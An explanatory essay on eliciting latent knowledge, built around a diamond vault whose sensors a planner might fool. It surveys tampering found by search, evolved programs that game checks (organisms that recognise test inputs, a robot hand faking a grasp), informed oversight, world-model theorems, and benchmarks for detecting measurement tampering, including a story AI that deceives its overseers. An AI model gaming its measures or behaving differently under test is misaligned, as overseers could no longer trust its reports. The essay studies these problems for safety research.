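Suppose that fooling the sensors takes 60 yes-or-no choices, such as whether each of 60 actuators moves at a certain moment, and that all 60 have to be right. A random plan gets each one right half the time, so its chance of getting them all right is

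2^−60 ≈ 1 / 1,150,000,000,000,000,000.

A search that draws a billion plans would produce about 10^−9 hits on average, so someone would have to run it about a billion times to expect one. A machine that tested a billion plans a second would take about 37 years on average to find one. If the sensors required 20 more correct choices, it would take about 38 million years.

This estimate assumes that there is only one way to fool the sensors. If there were a million ways, each with its own 60 choices, a billion random plans would give about 10^−3 hits instead of 10^−9. Developers cannot count the ways they haven't thought of. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs by copying them, varying the copies at random and keeping those that score best. In one experiment, programs scored well if their output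 was close to a target stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once, because one program had deleted the target files and every program tested without them got a perfect score.

Christiano also pointed out that a plan can build a separate AI and leave the tampering to it, and that the instructions for doing this might be short. The chance of tampering is then at least the chance of finding those instructions, however robust the sensors are. He thought developers could often deal with such plans separately, by watching closely for any plan that delegates work to another agent.

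If a random search finds the tampering, it does so by chance, because it only draws a plan and compares two numbers. Christiano and colleagues describe a human version, in which a person operating the vault comes upon a sequence of actions that exploits an obscure flaw. The operator probably found it by luck, so asking them about it would help little, since they would be as surprised as anyone watching.

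Random search is fairly safe if the real job is much easier than fooling the sensors. Suppose protecting the diamond takes 30 exact binary choices and tampering with the sensors takes 60. A billion random plans should then include about one that protects the diamond, and protective plans outnumber tampering ones by about a billion to one. Choosing by score doesn't change that ratio, so the search will almost always return real protection. But if protecting the diamond also takes 60 choices, the search will probably return nothing useful, and the developers will want a search that can learn from its failures.

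### Improving a plan one choice at a time

Now suppose that the score rises a little with each correct choice. A very simple program can take advantage of this:

```
plan = 60 random choices
best = score(plan)

for each of the 60 choices:
    trial = plan with this choice reversed
    if score(trial) > best:
        plan = trial
        best = score(trial)
```

The program scores the starting plan and 60 variations on it, and ends with every choice right. Each comparison gives one yes-or-no answer, and 60 such answers are just enough to pick out one plan from 2^60. So 61 evaluations find a plan that a billion random draws would almost certainly miss.

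The program stores a plan, its score and its place in the list of choices. It has no variable for a camera, a screen or a diamond, and it would run unchanged if the score measured how well a key fitted a lock. Only the score guided the search towards tampering, and the score can respond to tampering without anything representing it. A search that doesn't represent tampering can therefore easily fool sensors that are far too robust to be fooled by chance.

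The score for the robber's screens might rise in this way. A screen that goes up twice as fast spoils fewer frames of video, so a judge who dislikes the interruption might score each faster version slightly higher than the last, until the interruption falls between two frames.

With other deceptions, partial success is no better than failure. One commenter suggested to Christiano that the diamond could contain a tag that continually proves to the camera that it holds a secret key, without revealing the key. A forger with half the key would do no better than one with none.

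Many cases will lie somewhere in between. The score might rise only when a whole block of choices is right, in which case the search can try every setting of one block before it moves on to the next:

| Choices in each block | Evaluations needed, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61 |
| 10 | 6,139 |
| 20 | About 3.1 million |
| 30 | About 2.1 billion |
| 60 | About 1.15 billion billion |

In every row, a random plan has the same 2^−60 chance of fooling the sensors. Developers who tested their sensors with a billion random plans would almost certainly see no failures and would learn nothing about which row applied to them.

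They could also penalize failed tampering, so that a half-finished deception scores worse than none. A search that accepts only improvements would then reject it. But a penalty is also feedback, and it can lead a search to versions of the behaviour that avoid the penalty. Lehman and colleagues describe a case in which Charles Ofria was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while, then started to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they recognized them.

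Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. Some tasks sped up copying, and the programs evolved to perform them only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria eventually tracked copying rates down each line of descent and removed any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

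The first trick requires something like the knowledge that Christiano was looking for. The program behaves differently on the test inputs, so someone who studied its code could find the part that recognizes them. The second trick doesn't require this knowledge, because the program acts at random in both environments. Mutation and selection produced both tricks, so a program that gets past a check may not be able to recognize it.

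### Learning from trials instead of forecasts

A search can also work without a predictor, by carrying out each plan and measuring what happens. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs this way. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. The system built a model of these preferences, then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to find behaviour that the model rated highly. The training required human feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did.

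OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

The training starts with random movements, and the method does not need to predict what the camera will show after a given movement. Improvement by small steps could lead to the false grasp. To a single camera, a hand moving across the line of sight appears to approach the object even if the hand is still well in front of it, so a judge who cannot see depth would prefer each clip to the one before.

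OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth. The fix didn't require knowing whether the trained controller registered the gap between the hand and the object. It may have, but the judges would have approved the false grasp either way.

Trial and error of this kind needs little feedback. The same system learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. Each comparison carries at most one bit, so 900 of them can carry up to 15 times the 60 bits needed to pick out one plan from 2^60.

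Real trials also remove a protection that the planner in the vault had. Its search would discard a plan that relied on etheric interference, because the predictor could not forecast the effect. A search that runs the vault's motors and scores the resulting footage needs no forecast. If some motor speed set off the interference, the footage would score highly and the search would keep that speed.

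Something similar happened in 1996, when Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a chip whose internal connections a computer can rearrange. The task was to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, and after 5,000 generations a circuit did so perfectly. When Thompson switched off elements that were not connected to the main circuit, the circuit performed worse. According to Lehman and colleagues, it used subtle electromagnetic coupling between its parts, and it depended on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip and on the temperature of the lab. The evolutionary process only kept the circuits that performed best on the real chip, and no part of it contained a theory of electromagnetism.

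Thompson's circuit worked, at least in that lab. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported one in 2002 that was closer to a fake. They were trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal, but one of the evolved circuits was a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers and passed them on. They measured an oscillation at the output, as intended, but could not tell from the measurements where it came from.

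When a search tests plans through real trials, its failed attempts at tampering can be seen. A vault that learned the screen plan this way might first put up nine screens that anyone could see on the recordings, giving the owner nine chances to step in. A planner with a predictor makes the same mistakes in its forecasts, which nobody needs to watch. The robot hand could practise freely because it was in a simulation and because a clumsy attempt to grasp something looks harmless.

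### A network that proposes plans

A practical planner would probably not rely on random draws or one-at-a-time changes. Christiano and colleagues mention systems that train a network to suggest actions, or that search a tree of possible actions using learned rules of thumb. In either case, the developers have another trained model that might contain information about the plan's harms.

Suppose such a network proposes the 60-choice tampering plan once in every 1,000 attempts, about 10^15 times as often as chance would. The network must then hold, or be able to work out from its input, about 50 of the 60 bits that specify the plan, because random variation can supply only the other ten.

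Whether those 50 bits would help an overseer depends on what they are about. Developers might run an enormous search and then train a network to imitate its results. If the network can find in a moment a plan that took the search billions of evaluations, it must have learned facts that help locate the plan. An overseer who knew everything the network had learned would know those facts too, and might be able to tell from them what was wrong with the plan. This is the most promising case for a reporter that reads the search.

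But the network could also have memorized 60 actuator settings and a situation in which to use them, as a person might memorize a dance without knowing what the steps once stood for. The settings are enough to repeat the plan, but they include no information about what the camera will show or why.

Ordinary skill can also make tampering more likely. Suppose a network trained only to protect the diamond has learned to coordinate the vault's actuators, and any well-coordinated plan gets 40 of the 60 choices right. About one plan in a million would get the other 20 right by chance, so a billion proposals would include about 950 that fool the sensors. Christiano expected anything that proposes coherent actions to raise the chance of tampering along with the chance of success, so the sensors would have to withstand competent plans in general, which is much harder than withstanding random ones.

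Developers who managed that would still have to show that the network distinguishes deliberate tampering from doing the job as intended. Christiano considered this the main obstacle. He argued that if a predictor can forecast success without distinguishing the two, there is no obvious reason why a network could not also propose successful plans without distinguishing them.

He did not think one followed automatically from the other. For instance, his own arithmetic example does not carry over easily, because people usually construct a large number like 561 by choosing its factors first, so they know it is not prime. Building something that passes a test may often require more understanding than applying the test, but nobody has shown that it always does.

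The way developers train the network gives a reason for doubt. Trial-and-error training is itself a search, through possible networks instead of possible plans. In discussions of how to oversee such training, one participant imagined an agent whose reasoning is unrelated to its overseer but happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation. The agent gets a high reward, and training strengthens that reasoning. Any selection for exploiting the flaw happened during training, so someone who inspected the finished agent for a plan to deceive would not find one.

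Another participant expected the most worrying attacks to come from the trained model, since the training process is much less intelligent. He also expected training to change a model gradually enough for people to check earlier versions. If developers had saved 1,000 versions, and every version after a certain point failed the check, they could find the last good one in about ten checks by repeatedly halving the range. The first participant replied that a simple training process could eventually find every flaw if it had far more computing power than the model. Language models have learned to exploit flaws in the programs that grade them, although that alone does not show what they represent when doing so.

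### An overseer who sees only the finished plan

The owner might ask a more capable AI to check every plan before the vault carries it out. Taylor et al. (2016) list a version of this idea, *informed oversight*, as one of eight research topics in alignment. They ask how to train a system to act in ways that help an intelligent overseer assess its performance accurately.

Christiano's first example was an AI that is supposed to produce original art but could plagiarize instead. The AI needs to find only one obscure picture to copy, while an overseer who sees only the result may have to compare it with every picture the AI could have known about.

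An overseer that is more intelligent than an agent may still misjudge the agent's output. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work that covers AI alignment, describes an agent A that produces an output y, and an overseer B that rewards it with B(y), an estimate of the output's true value U(y). If A cannot predict errors in the estimate, maximizing B(y) is, from A's perspective, the same as maximizing U(y). But while choosing y, A may have had thoughts that B never has.

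Suppose A solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and gives B only some of the digits, which are valuable only if they belong to a complete solution. Even if B is better at Sudoku than A, B could find a different solution and still not know whether A's digits can be completed. If A gave B the full grid, B could check it in a minute.

The overseer of the vault would likewise benefit from seeing how the search arrived at its plan. A search that improves the screen step by step contains no concept of tampering, but its records may include discarded video forecasts in which the screen is plainly visible. Someone who watched them could work out what the final plan was doing. The records of a random search would probably be less helpful, because the chosen plan need not have been developed from an earlier one. A trained network may produce its plan in a single step, in which case any near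 misses occurred during training, perhaps months earlier.

The overseer could also reject every plan they don't understand, but Christiano raised the familiar objection, in a discussion of informed oversight, that this rules out some of the most effective plans. If the overseer accepts plans they don't understand because such plans have worked before, they are again judging by appearances, and the system may have information about those appearances that the overseer lacks.

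A participant in that discussion asked whether this was any worse than people making their own decisions. Someone with an imperfect detector of network attacks might try one defence after another until the alarms stop, then use that one everywhere, without realizing that it works by making the detector miss attacks. Christiano replied that people who make sophisticated decisions usually understand why they work, except when they rely on luck or on a very powerful search. He agreed that powerful searches are frightening for the same reason no matter who runs them.

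### Harms that are rare unless someone selects them

Christiano and colleagues would not ask the AI about manipulation so subtle that its victim could not recognize it even afterwards. Instead, they would rely on its rarity alone. They argue that such manipulation is "rare by default" and happens only because someone has chosen their actions very carefully.

In one example, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible chooses a ten-second advertisement to show someone. Five years later, the viewer decides paperclips are wonderful and spends their time making them. The viewer can look back over those years without noticing anything wrong, so an AI that aims to please the viewer has no reason to warn them about the advertisement.

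Before seeing it, though, the viewer had no strong preference among the many advertisements they might have seen. If there were a million and only one had this effect, 999,999 of the viewer's possible future selves would think a life spent on paperclips was bad. An AI that consulted all of them would side with the majority, without having to understand how the advertisement worked or even know that anyone had manipulated the viewer.

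This approach depends less on what is inside the search than Christiano's idea of "trying" does. The program that finds a plan in 61 evaluations contains nothing for a reporter to read, but the plan it finds is still one in a billion billion, and comparing it with other plans can reveal that. The AI must be able to work out what would have happened in the other cases, which Christiano and colleagues expect to be much harder when those cases depend on someone else's choices.

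Rarity is also a poor guide to whether an outcome is bad. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people can reason well only in a narrow range of atmospheres and slowly go mad in any other. An AI that considered every possible mixture of gases would find that most lead to madness, and it might conclude that the few people who stayed sane had gone wrong. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues would give extra weight to conditions like those people are adapted to.

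The vault's owner would need a similar correction, because very few sequences of actuator movements can stop a skilled robber. A comparison with random plans would therefore flag a successful defence of the diamond as readily as it flagged the screen.

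## Theorems on when successful agents must model their world

The vault's planner only has to find plans that make the video look good. Systems with broader tasks may need to model more of their world, and several researchers have tried to prove how much more. The owner wants a theorem showing that any planner able to produce misleading video must contain a model of the room, including the diamond. How close the existing theorems come depends on which tasks they assume the planner can do and what they count as a model.

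### A regulator that does the same thing every night

The oldest of these results is about regulators, systems that act to keep some outcome steady, as a cow's brain keeps its blood at one temperature. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, write S for what happens in the system, R for the regulator's response and Z for the outcome, which S and R together determine. They measure success by the entropy H(Z), the spread of the outcomes in bits, which is 0 if the outcome is always the same and 1 if there are two equally likely outcomes. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible.

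They prove that the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of what happens in the system:

R = h(S).

All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given event must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, the regulator could use the one with the more common outcome more often. This would make the outcomes more uneven and lower their entropy, but an optimal regulator already keeps that entropy at its minimum. The regulator can therefore keep one response to each event and drop the rest. Conant and Ashby call the simplified regulator a model of the system. They accept that some optimal regulators are not models in this sense, but regard those as "unnecessarily complex".

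Suppose a robber comes on half of all nights, the vault cannot stop the robber, and the regulator can choose only whether to raise the screen.

| Regulator | Video on a quiet night | Video on a robbery night | Entropy | A "model"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises the screen | Intact room | Robbery | 1 bit | Not optimal |
| Raises it only when the robber comes | Intact room | Intact room | 0 | Yes |
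| Raises it every night | Intact room | Intact room | 0 | Yes |
| Raises it when the robber comes and tosses a coin on quiet nights | Intact room | Intact room | 0 | No |

A timer could do the third regulator's job. It has no information about whether the robber came, yet it counts as a model because a constant function is still a function. Entropy doesn't measure whether the outcome is good, so a machine that threw the diamond away and left the camera pointing at an empty pedestal would also score 0.

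More than 1,700 works cite the paper, according to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, but people still dispute whether it proves what its title claims. Wentworth wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the title and summary may be the most misleading he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. His main complaint was that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system. A regulator that just copied its input to its output would count as a model, however complicated the system.

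### Keeping what a later task may need

Wentworth repaired the theorem in stages. He first gave the regulator some data X instead of the true state S, and replaced low entropy with high expected utility. If two sets of data imply the same probabilities for S, they pose the same decision problem, so the simplest optimal regulator responds to them in the same way. It therefore behaves like a regulator that works out P(S | X), the probability of each state given the data, and then decides using only those probabilities. But a regulator can behave like this without ever working out the probabilities. (*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this version to outcomes that are partly random.)

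To show that something inside the regulator must be a model, Wentworth split its information into two rounds. The regulator sees X, keeps a summary M and loses access to X. It then receives a second message that determines its task, and acts on M and that message. He needs four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- The information arrives in stages, so the regulator has to store some of it.
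- The regulator stores as little as it can while still deciding optimally.
- The tasks are varied enough that whenever two sets of data imply different probabilities for S, at least one task has a different best response.

Under these conditions,

M(x) = M(x′) exactly when P(S | x) = P(S | x′).

If the states have the same probabilities given x as given x′, each task has the same best response to both, and remembering any difference between them would waste memory. If the probabilities differ, some task needs different responses, which the regulator can give only if its summaries of x and x′ differ. So M encodes the probabilities of the states and nothing else.

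Unlike the 1970 theorem, this result is about what a system stores. But it depends on the tasks being varied. If they aren't, limited memory discourages modelling, because a regulator that stores as little as it can will drop any distinction that none of its tasks requires, much as Shimi's efficient predictor stopped tracking the diamond once the sensors were fooled.

### Really safe, or only looking safe

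Suppose the vault is in one of two equally likely states. Either the diamond is on its pedestal and the camera shows it, or the screen is up and the diamond is gone. The current video is the same in both states, but the planner has seen earlier footage that reveals which state the vault is in. Whether the planner has to remember this depends on its task.

| Task | Best action if the diamond is really safe | Best action if it only looks safe | Cost of forgetting which |
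|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the video looking good | Do nothing | Do nothing | None |
| Keep the video looking good, with a bonus if a jeweller finds the diamond next week | Do nothing | Do nothing | None |
| Make the video show the diamond turned round | Turn the pedestal | Change the film | Fails half the time |
| Open to visitors if the diamond is there, otherwise call the police | Open | Call the police | Fails half the time |

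In the last task, a planner that has forgotten opens the vault with some probability q, which must be the same in both states. Its chance of success is

½q + ½(1 − q) = ½,

whatever q is. A planner that remembers always succeeds.

A task that pays the same for every action in both states cannot force the distinction. The second task pays more when the diamond is really safe, but that isn't enough either, because the planner can do nothing to earn the bonus once the diamond is gone. For the distinction to matter, the two states must reward different actions. (A search that uses only the Fermat test has no reason to distinguish 561 from a prime, because returning either one counts as success.)

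The third task scores only the video, but it still forces the planner to distinguish a real view from a film. So developers can force a planner to represent some kinds of tampering even if all their sensors are fooled. This task doesn't force the planner to represent the theft, because changing the film is the right action whether or not the diamond is still behind the screen. The last task does, but to train a planner on it, the developers must be able to score it, which requires some evidence about the diamond that the screen doesn't hide.

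The distinction also has to matter often enough. If only 1% of the planner's tasks are like the last one, forgetting costs it half of those, and it still succeeds 99.5% of the time. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a general version of this. He considers pairs of histories that end in the same observation, like the two states above. A test asks the agent to bet on whether some event will follow. Suppose the event has a probability of at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after the other. If f is the share of cases in which the agent's memory is the same for both histories although the test separates them in this way, then

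average regret ≥ f × 2γ / (1 + 2γ),

where regret is the fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent loses. When the events are nearly certain, γ is close to ½ and the right-hand side is close to f/2, as in the example. Nayebi draws the general lesson that no theorem can force an agent to distinguish internal states that its goals never test.

His theorem also doesn't specify what form the memory takes. A planner that saved all the earlier footage would have different memories in the two states, so it would satisfy the inequality. But until a task required it, the planner might not check the footage to see whether the screen had gone up. If the owner asked about the screen before then, the answer would follow from the stored footage, but the planner would not yet have computed it.

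### An agent that copes with changed circumstances

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) keeps the agent's goal fixed and varies its environment. The agent is told how someone has changed the environment, for instance by fixing one variable at a certain value, and must then make a good decision without retraining. It must do this for every such change to any variable, and for random mixtures of changes.

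Let π*_σ be an optimal policy after the change σ. Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all environments that meet their assumptions, the collection

{π*_σ : σ is any mixture of such changes}

determines the causal diagram and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the agent's utility. If the agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible by at most δ, one can still recover an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. They also prove the converse, that such a model is enough to find good decisions.

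The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a guard gets 1 point for opening the vault if the diamond is there or calling the police if it is gone, and 0 points for getting it wrong. An observer wants to know p, the probability that the diamond stays in place when someone raises the screen. The observer tells the guard that with probability q someone has raised the screen, and that otherwise someone has made sure the diamond is on its pedestal. The expected points are:

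- 1 − q + qp for opening
- q(1 − p) for calling the police.

These are equal when q = 1/(2(1 − p)). If an optimal guard switches from opening to calling the police at q = 62.5%, p is 20%. The observer can then find the probability with the screen held down. If it differs from 20%, raising the screen affects what happens to the diamond.

This theorem comes closest to what the owner wants. Even if the utility is just the score for the video, the diamond's position affects it whenever the screen is down. An agent that could cope with someone tearing down the screen would therefore need to have learned how the diamond behaves. The theorem would not cover a held-out camera, which has no effect on the score.

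But the vault's planner does not meet the assumptions. The theorem requires that the agent's decision not affect the environment variables that determine its utility. That suits a system that classifies pictures, but not one that moves actuators. Richens and Everitt expect that this restriction can be lifted, since it mainly simplifies their proofs. The assumption that the planner copes with every change is harder to justify, because developers who have only seen it work with the screen intact do not know how it would behave if the screen came down.

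"Almost all" means that the exceptions would have probability 0 if one drew the details of the environment at random from a smooth distribution. Richens and Everitt give the example of a variable that changes the spread of the utility but never its average, so an optimal agent can ignore it. Such an exact balance would be very unlikely to arise by chance in nature, but a search for tampering is looking for something similar, a plan under which the diamond has exactly no effect on the video.

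Finally, the theorem recovers general relationships. An agent may have learned that the diamond stays in place 20% of the time after the screen goes up, without working out whether it stayed there tonight.

### A world model recovered from choices between goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the goals instead, and allows the agent's actions to change the world. The agent receives a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The agent can see the full state of the world. The world has finitely many states, its transition probabilities never change, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.

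Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The agent's choices alone then determine an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, suppose that bolting the door against the robber saves the diamond 70% of the time. The agent will face the robber ten times and bolt the door each time, but it must first choose one of two goals: that the diamond survives at most r times, or more than r times. The second goal is more likely to succeed when r is 6 (about 65%), and the first when r is 7 (about 62%), so an optimal agent switches from the second goal to the first as r goes from 6 to 7. An observer who sees only this switch can infer that bolting the door works between about 65% and 74% of the time. Goals that cover more encounters narrow the range.

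The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an action causes a theft once in 1,000 attempts, then even with n = 101 and δ = 0 the bound allows an error of about 4.5 in 1,000, so an estimate of zero would satisfy it. There is also no guarantee for agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every one-step goal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

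They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error in the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. So an agent's choices can reveal a fairly accurate model even when the agent fails completely at some goals.

Two of the assumptions rule out the cases that worry the owner most. The first is that the agent can get from any state to any other, so a stolen diamond can always be returned and a screen can always be taken down. Shimi's plans, however, involve tampering that is never undone. The second is that the agent sees the full state, including the real diamond, whereas the vault's predictor has difficulty because it has only sensor data.

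*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the need for full observation and allows agents to choose at random. Its goals are still about the real state of the world, not how it looks, although the theorem now seems to apply to the vault. In the proof, the agent first makes one informed choice, then moves at random until the required situations have come up often enough. It needs to know the odds to make that choice, but it never has to know what state it is in. As Cifuentes notes, it can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. In the vault, such an agent could know exactly how often bolting the door works and be unable to tell whether the diamond is there now.

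Cifuentes also considers goals about observations, and the vault's score is effectively a goal of this kind. He points out that an optimal agent then need not know the underlying world. For example, if every state looked the same, the agent would gain nothing by distinguishing them. He leaves open which parts of a world model one could still recover.

Even a single goal requires some information. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for any reward that isn't constant contains n log m bits of information about the environment, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. With 1,000 states and four actions, that is 2,000 bits. An observer can learn from these bits which environments would make those actions the best ones, but not necessarily where the diamond is, since doing nothing can be the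 best policy for the video in both states of the earlier example.

### Extracting a model and finding one inside

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent "contains" a world model in the sense that its policy encodes one. The policy is everything the agent would do for every goal and history. *General agents need world models*, as the conference version of their paper is titled, does not claim that the agent uses the model to plan, and it draws no deeper conclusions about what the agent knows.

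In the example of the bolted door, the figure of 70% need not appear anywhere in the agent. The agent could be following a list of 11 answers, one for each value of r. The answers depend on the probability, but no single answer represents it. Each choice between two goals gives an observer one bit, so the observer needs about four well-chosen questions to find where the agent switches, and can then estimate the probability from that point. The same is true of all 2,000 transitions in a world with 20 states and five actions. With goals of 50 repetitions each, a list of about 100,000 opening choices would be enough for the proof.

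A stored list of answers is much less plausible for an agent that can handle every goal. Cifuentes counts on the order of 2^2,000 goals in that small world, even if each goal has at most two alternatives and at most ten steps. No machine could store an answer to each, so the agent must work its answers out from something more compact, and a model of the world is the obvious candidate. This gives good reason to expect broadly capable systems to have such a model, though the theorems do not prove that they do or determine what form the model takes.

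People also use the word "model" loosely enough to cover both cases. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning surprisingly ambiguous and notes that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model. Research on artificial life has produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that covers such systems, but the model it refers to is in an observer's interpretation of the system, where a reporter can't read it.

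The owner may still be able to use a model that exists only in behaviour. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting one from a capable agent to help supervise it in settings that people don't understand, and they cite the original ELK report for that problem. In the vault example, the owner could have the planner choose between opening the vault and calling the police. If the planner was good at this task, the owner could tell from its choice whether the diamond was there, without looking inside the planner. But the owner would need a reason to believe that it was still good at the task after tampering. If developers had scored its training by what the cameras showed, it might have learned to open the vault whenever the video looked good.

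One choice also reveals little about how confident the planner is. The planner would open the vault whether it put the chance of the diamond being there at 60% or 99%. Nayebi proves that simple bets like this cannot in general recover an agent's probabilities, even if the agent always bets optimally. To recover them, he offers the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, and varies the odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect play, the typical error is at most 5 percentage points.

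Finding out whether a system stores a model requires examining its internals. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment on a network that other researchers had trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found the state of the board in the network's internal activity, and when they altered it, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Unlike a list of the network's moves, these results are evidence that it both stores and uses a model of the board.

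Looking inside an agent can also reveal knowledge that its behaviour doesn't show. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with an excellent model of the world might still plan badly, and its failures would make the model hard to recover from its behaviour. They also warn that results from a *probe*, a small program trained on labelled examples to read facts from a network's activity, can be ambiguous. The model might be in the network, in the probe, or partly in each. If the planner had only saved the earlier footage, a powerful enough probe could learn to spot the screen going up, and the owner might then mistake the probe's inference for the planner's.

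## What trained models represent when they exploit a flawed measure

A model may exploit a flaw in how developers measure its work without representing the flaw. The theorems leave this possibility open, but experiments on trained models can test it. They produce evidence of four grades, which the screen plan can illustrate:

- *Exploited:* the plan succeeds because the screen fools the camera.
- *Stated:* the planner mentions that the screen fools the camera, either when someone asks or in its *written reasoning*, the text that many language models produce before they act.
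- *Readable:* someone who examines the planner's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, can tell from them that the screen fools the camera.
- *Used:* the planner acts differently if someone changes what it represents about the screen and nothing else.

The search that returned 561 exploited the number's factors without stating or storing them. A model's statements can be wrong, and a fact that researchers can read from its internals may not affect what it does. Testing whether the model uses the fact avoids both problems, as long as researchers change the model's representation and not the situation itself. Taking down the screen would show only that the score depends on the screen.

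### Looking for the diamond in a code model

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, trained language models to predict measurements and then searched the models' activations for the true outcome. One of the paper's datasets consists of variations on the vault program, in which a protector and a robber each take a few actions. A 350-million-parameter model learns to predict from a program's text whether the three measurements will indicate a diamond. In one program, the protector overwrites two of the measurements and puts a rock as hard as a diamond in the vault. The robber then takes the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate that a diamond is there.

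The training data included 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, all the measurements indicated that the diamond was there when it was gone. The researchers wanted a detector that would score real diamonds higher than faked ones without training on labelled fakes. Guessing would score a real diamond above a faked one half the time.

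The obvious method, training a probe on the trusted programs, has the same difficulty as training a reporter. In these programs, the diamond is in the vault exactly when all three measurements indicate it is, so the probe can learn either fact. The activations are certain to contain the fact about the measurements, because the model is trained to predict them.

Roger and colleagues therefore tried removing that fact first. Let d be the difference between the model's average activations when all the measurements indicate a diamond and when they don't. From the activations z for each program, the researchers subtract the part that lies along d:

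z′ = z − (z·d / d·d) d.

A weighted sum of the numbers in z′ can no longer predict the measurements. If a probe can still fit the trusted programs, it must be using other information, possibly about the diamond.

Another technique uses examples of tampering that fakes some measurements but not others, so the measurements disagree. The researchers trained a probe on the model's activations to recognize such programs, then applied it to programs in which all three measurements agreed. The probe can detect tampering that fakes all three if the model's activations resemble those for partial tampering.

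These techniques and two others all beat simple baselines on the vault programs, even when the researchers obscured the code. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how close the techniques came to a probe trained on the true answers, describing the gap as small in some places and large in another. Their other three datasets were harder:

| Dataset | Accuracy of the forecasts | Detection without the true answers |
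|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | 0.93 | Four techniques beat the baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | 0.91 | The best technique beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Texts edited according to hidden conditions | 0.75 | The best technique beat the baselines but fell well short of a probe trained on the true answers |
| Functions with test cases | 0.80 | No technique beat the simplest baselines |

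(Accuracy here is the chance that the model ranks a case in which every measurement looks good above one in which some do not.)

In the stories, an AI has to reach a profit target, and sometimes it fools the auditor instead. A probe trained on the true answers could separate real successes from faked ones almost perfectly. But the stories often reveal the deception. In one, the AI says it chose "not to meet the goal, but to make my overseers believe I had". A model that represents the deception may only have understood a sentence in its input. The vault's predictor receives a list of actuator movements, which contains no such sentence.

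The vault programs are a better test, but they don't show whether the probes detected tampering or theft. When Roger and colleagues evaluated their detectors, they left out programs in which someone had tampered with a measurement but the diamond was still there. Every remaining fake involved both tampering and theft, so a probe that detected only tampering would get the same score as one that detected only theft. They excluded those programs because either kind of detector could remove the incentive to tamper.

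People also wrote all the tampering by hand. No search selected these programs for producing good measurements, and nothing pushed the models to hide information from the probes. The results therefore show what a predictor can represent about handwritten tampering, but not what it would represent about tampering found by a search.

### A forecast that needs only the tests

The functions with test cases most resemble the Fermat test. Suppose a programmer is asked for a function that adds two numbers, x and y, but writes one that returns 2x. It passes a test that 1 + 1 is 2 and another that 2 + 2 is 4. A model can predict both results by doubling 1 and doubling 2, without computing whether the function adds x and y.

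Roger and colleagues acknowledge that their predictor might check only whether the lines of code that a test runs contain a mistake. If so, it would have no representation of the function's correctness for a probe to find, which would fit their techniques' failure on this dataset. But the techniques could also have failed because the predictor forecast the tests poorly, or because wrong functions often fail some tests without any tampering, so disagreement between tests is not a sign of tampering.

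Even a probe trained on the true answers might not show whether a model has worked out a fact. If the probe computes only a weighted sum of activations, it can miss a fact that the model stores in a more complicated form. Researchers can instead retrain the whole network on the true answers, but the network may then learn the fact during retraining. Roger and colleagues conclude that no simple test can confirm that a predictor works out the truth as a step in making its forecast.

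Results from later work on mechanistic anomaly detection are similarly ambiguous. Johnston and colleagues got their mixed results from many combinations of internal features and scoring rules. When a detector fails, the model may have used the same mechanism on normal and anomalous inputs, or the detector may have measured the wrong internal features.

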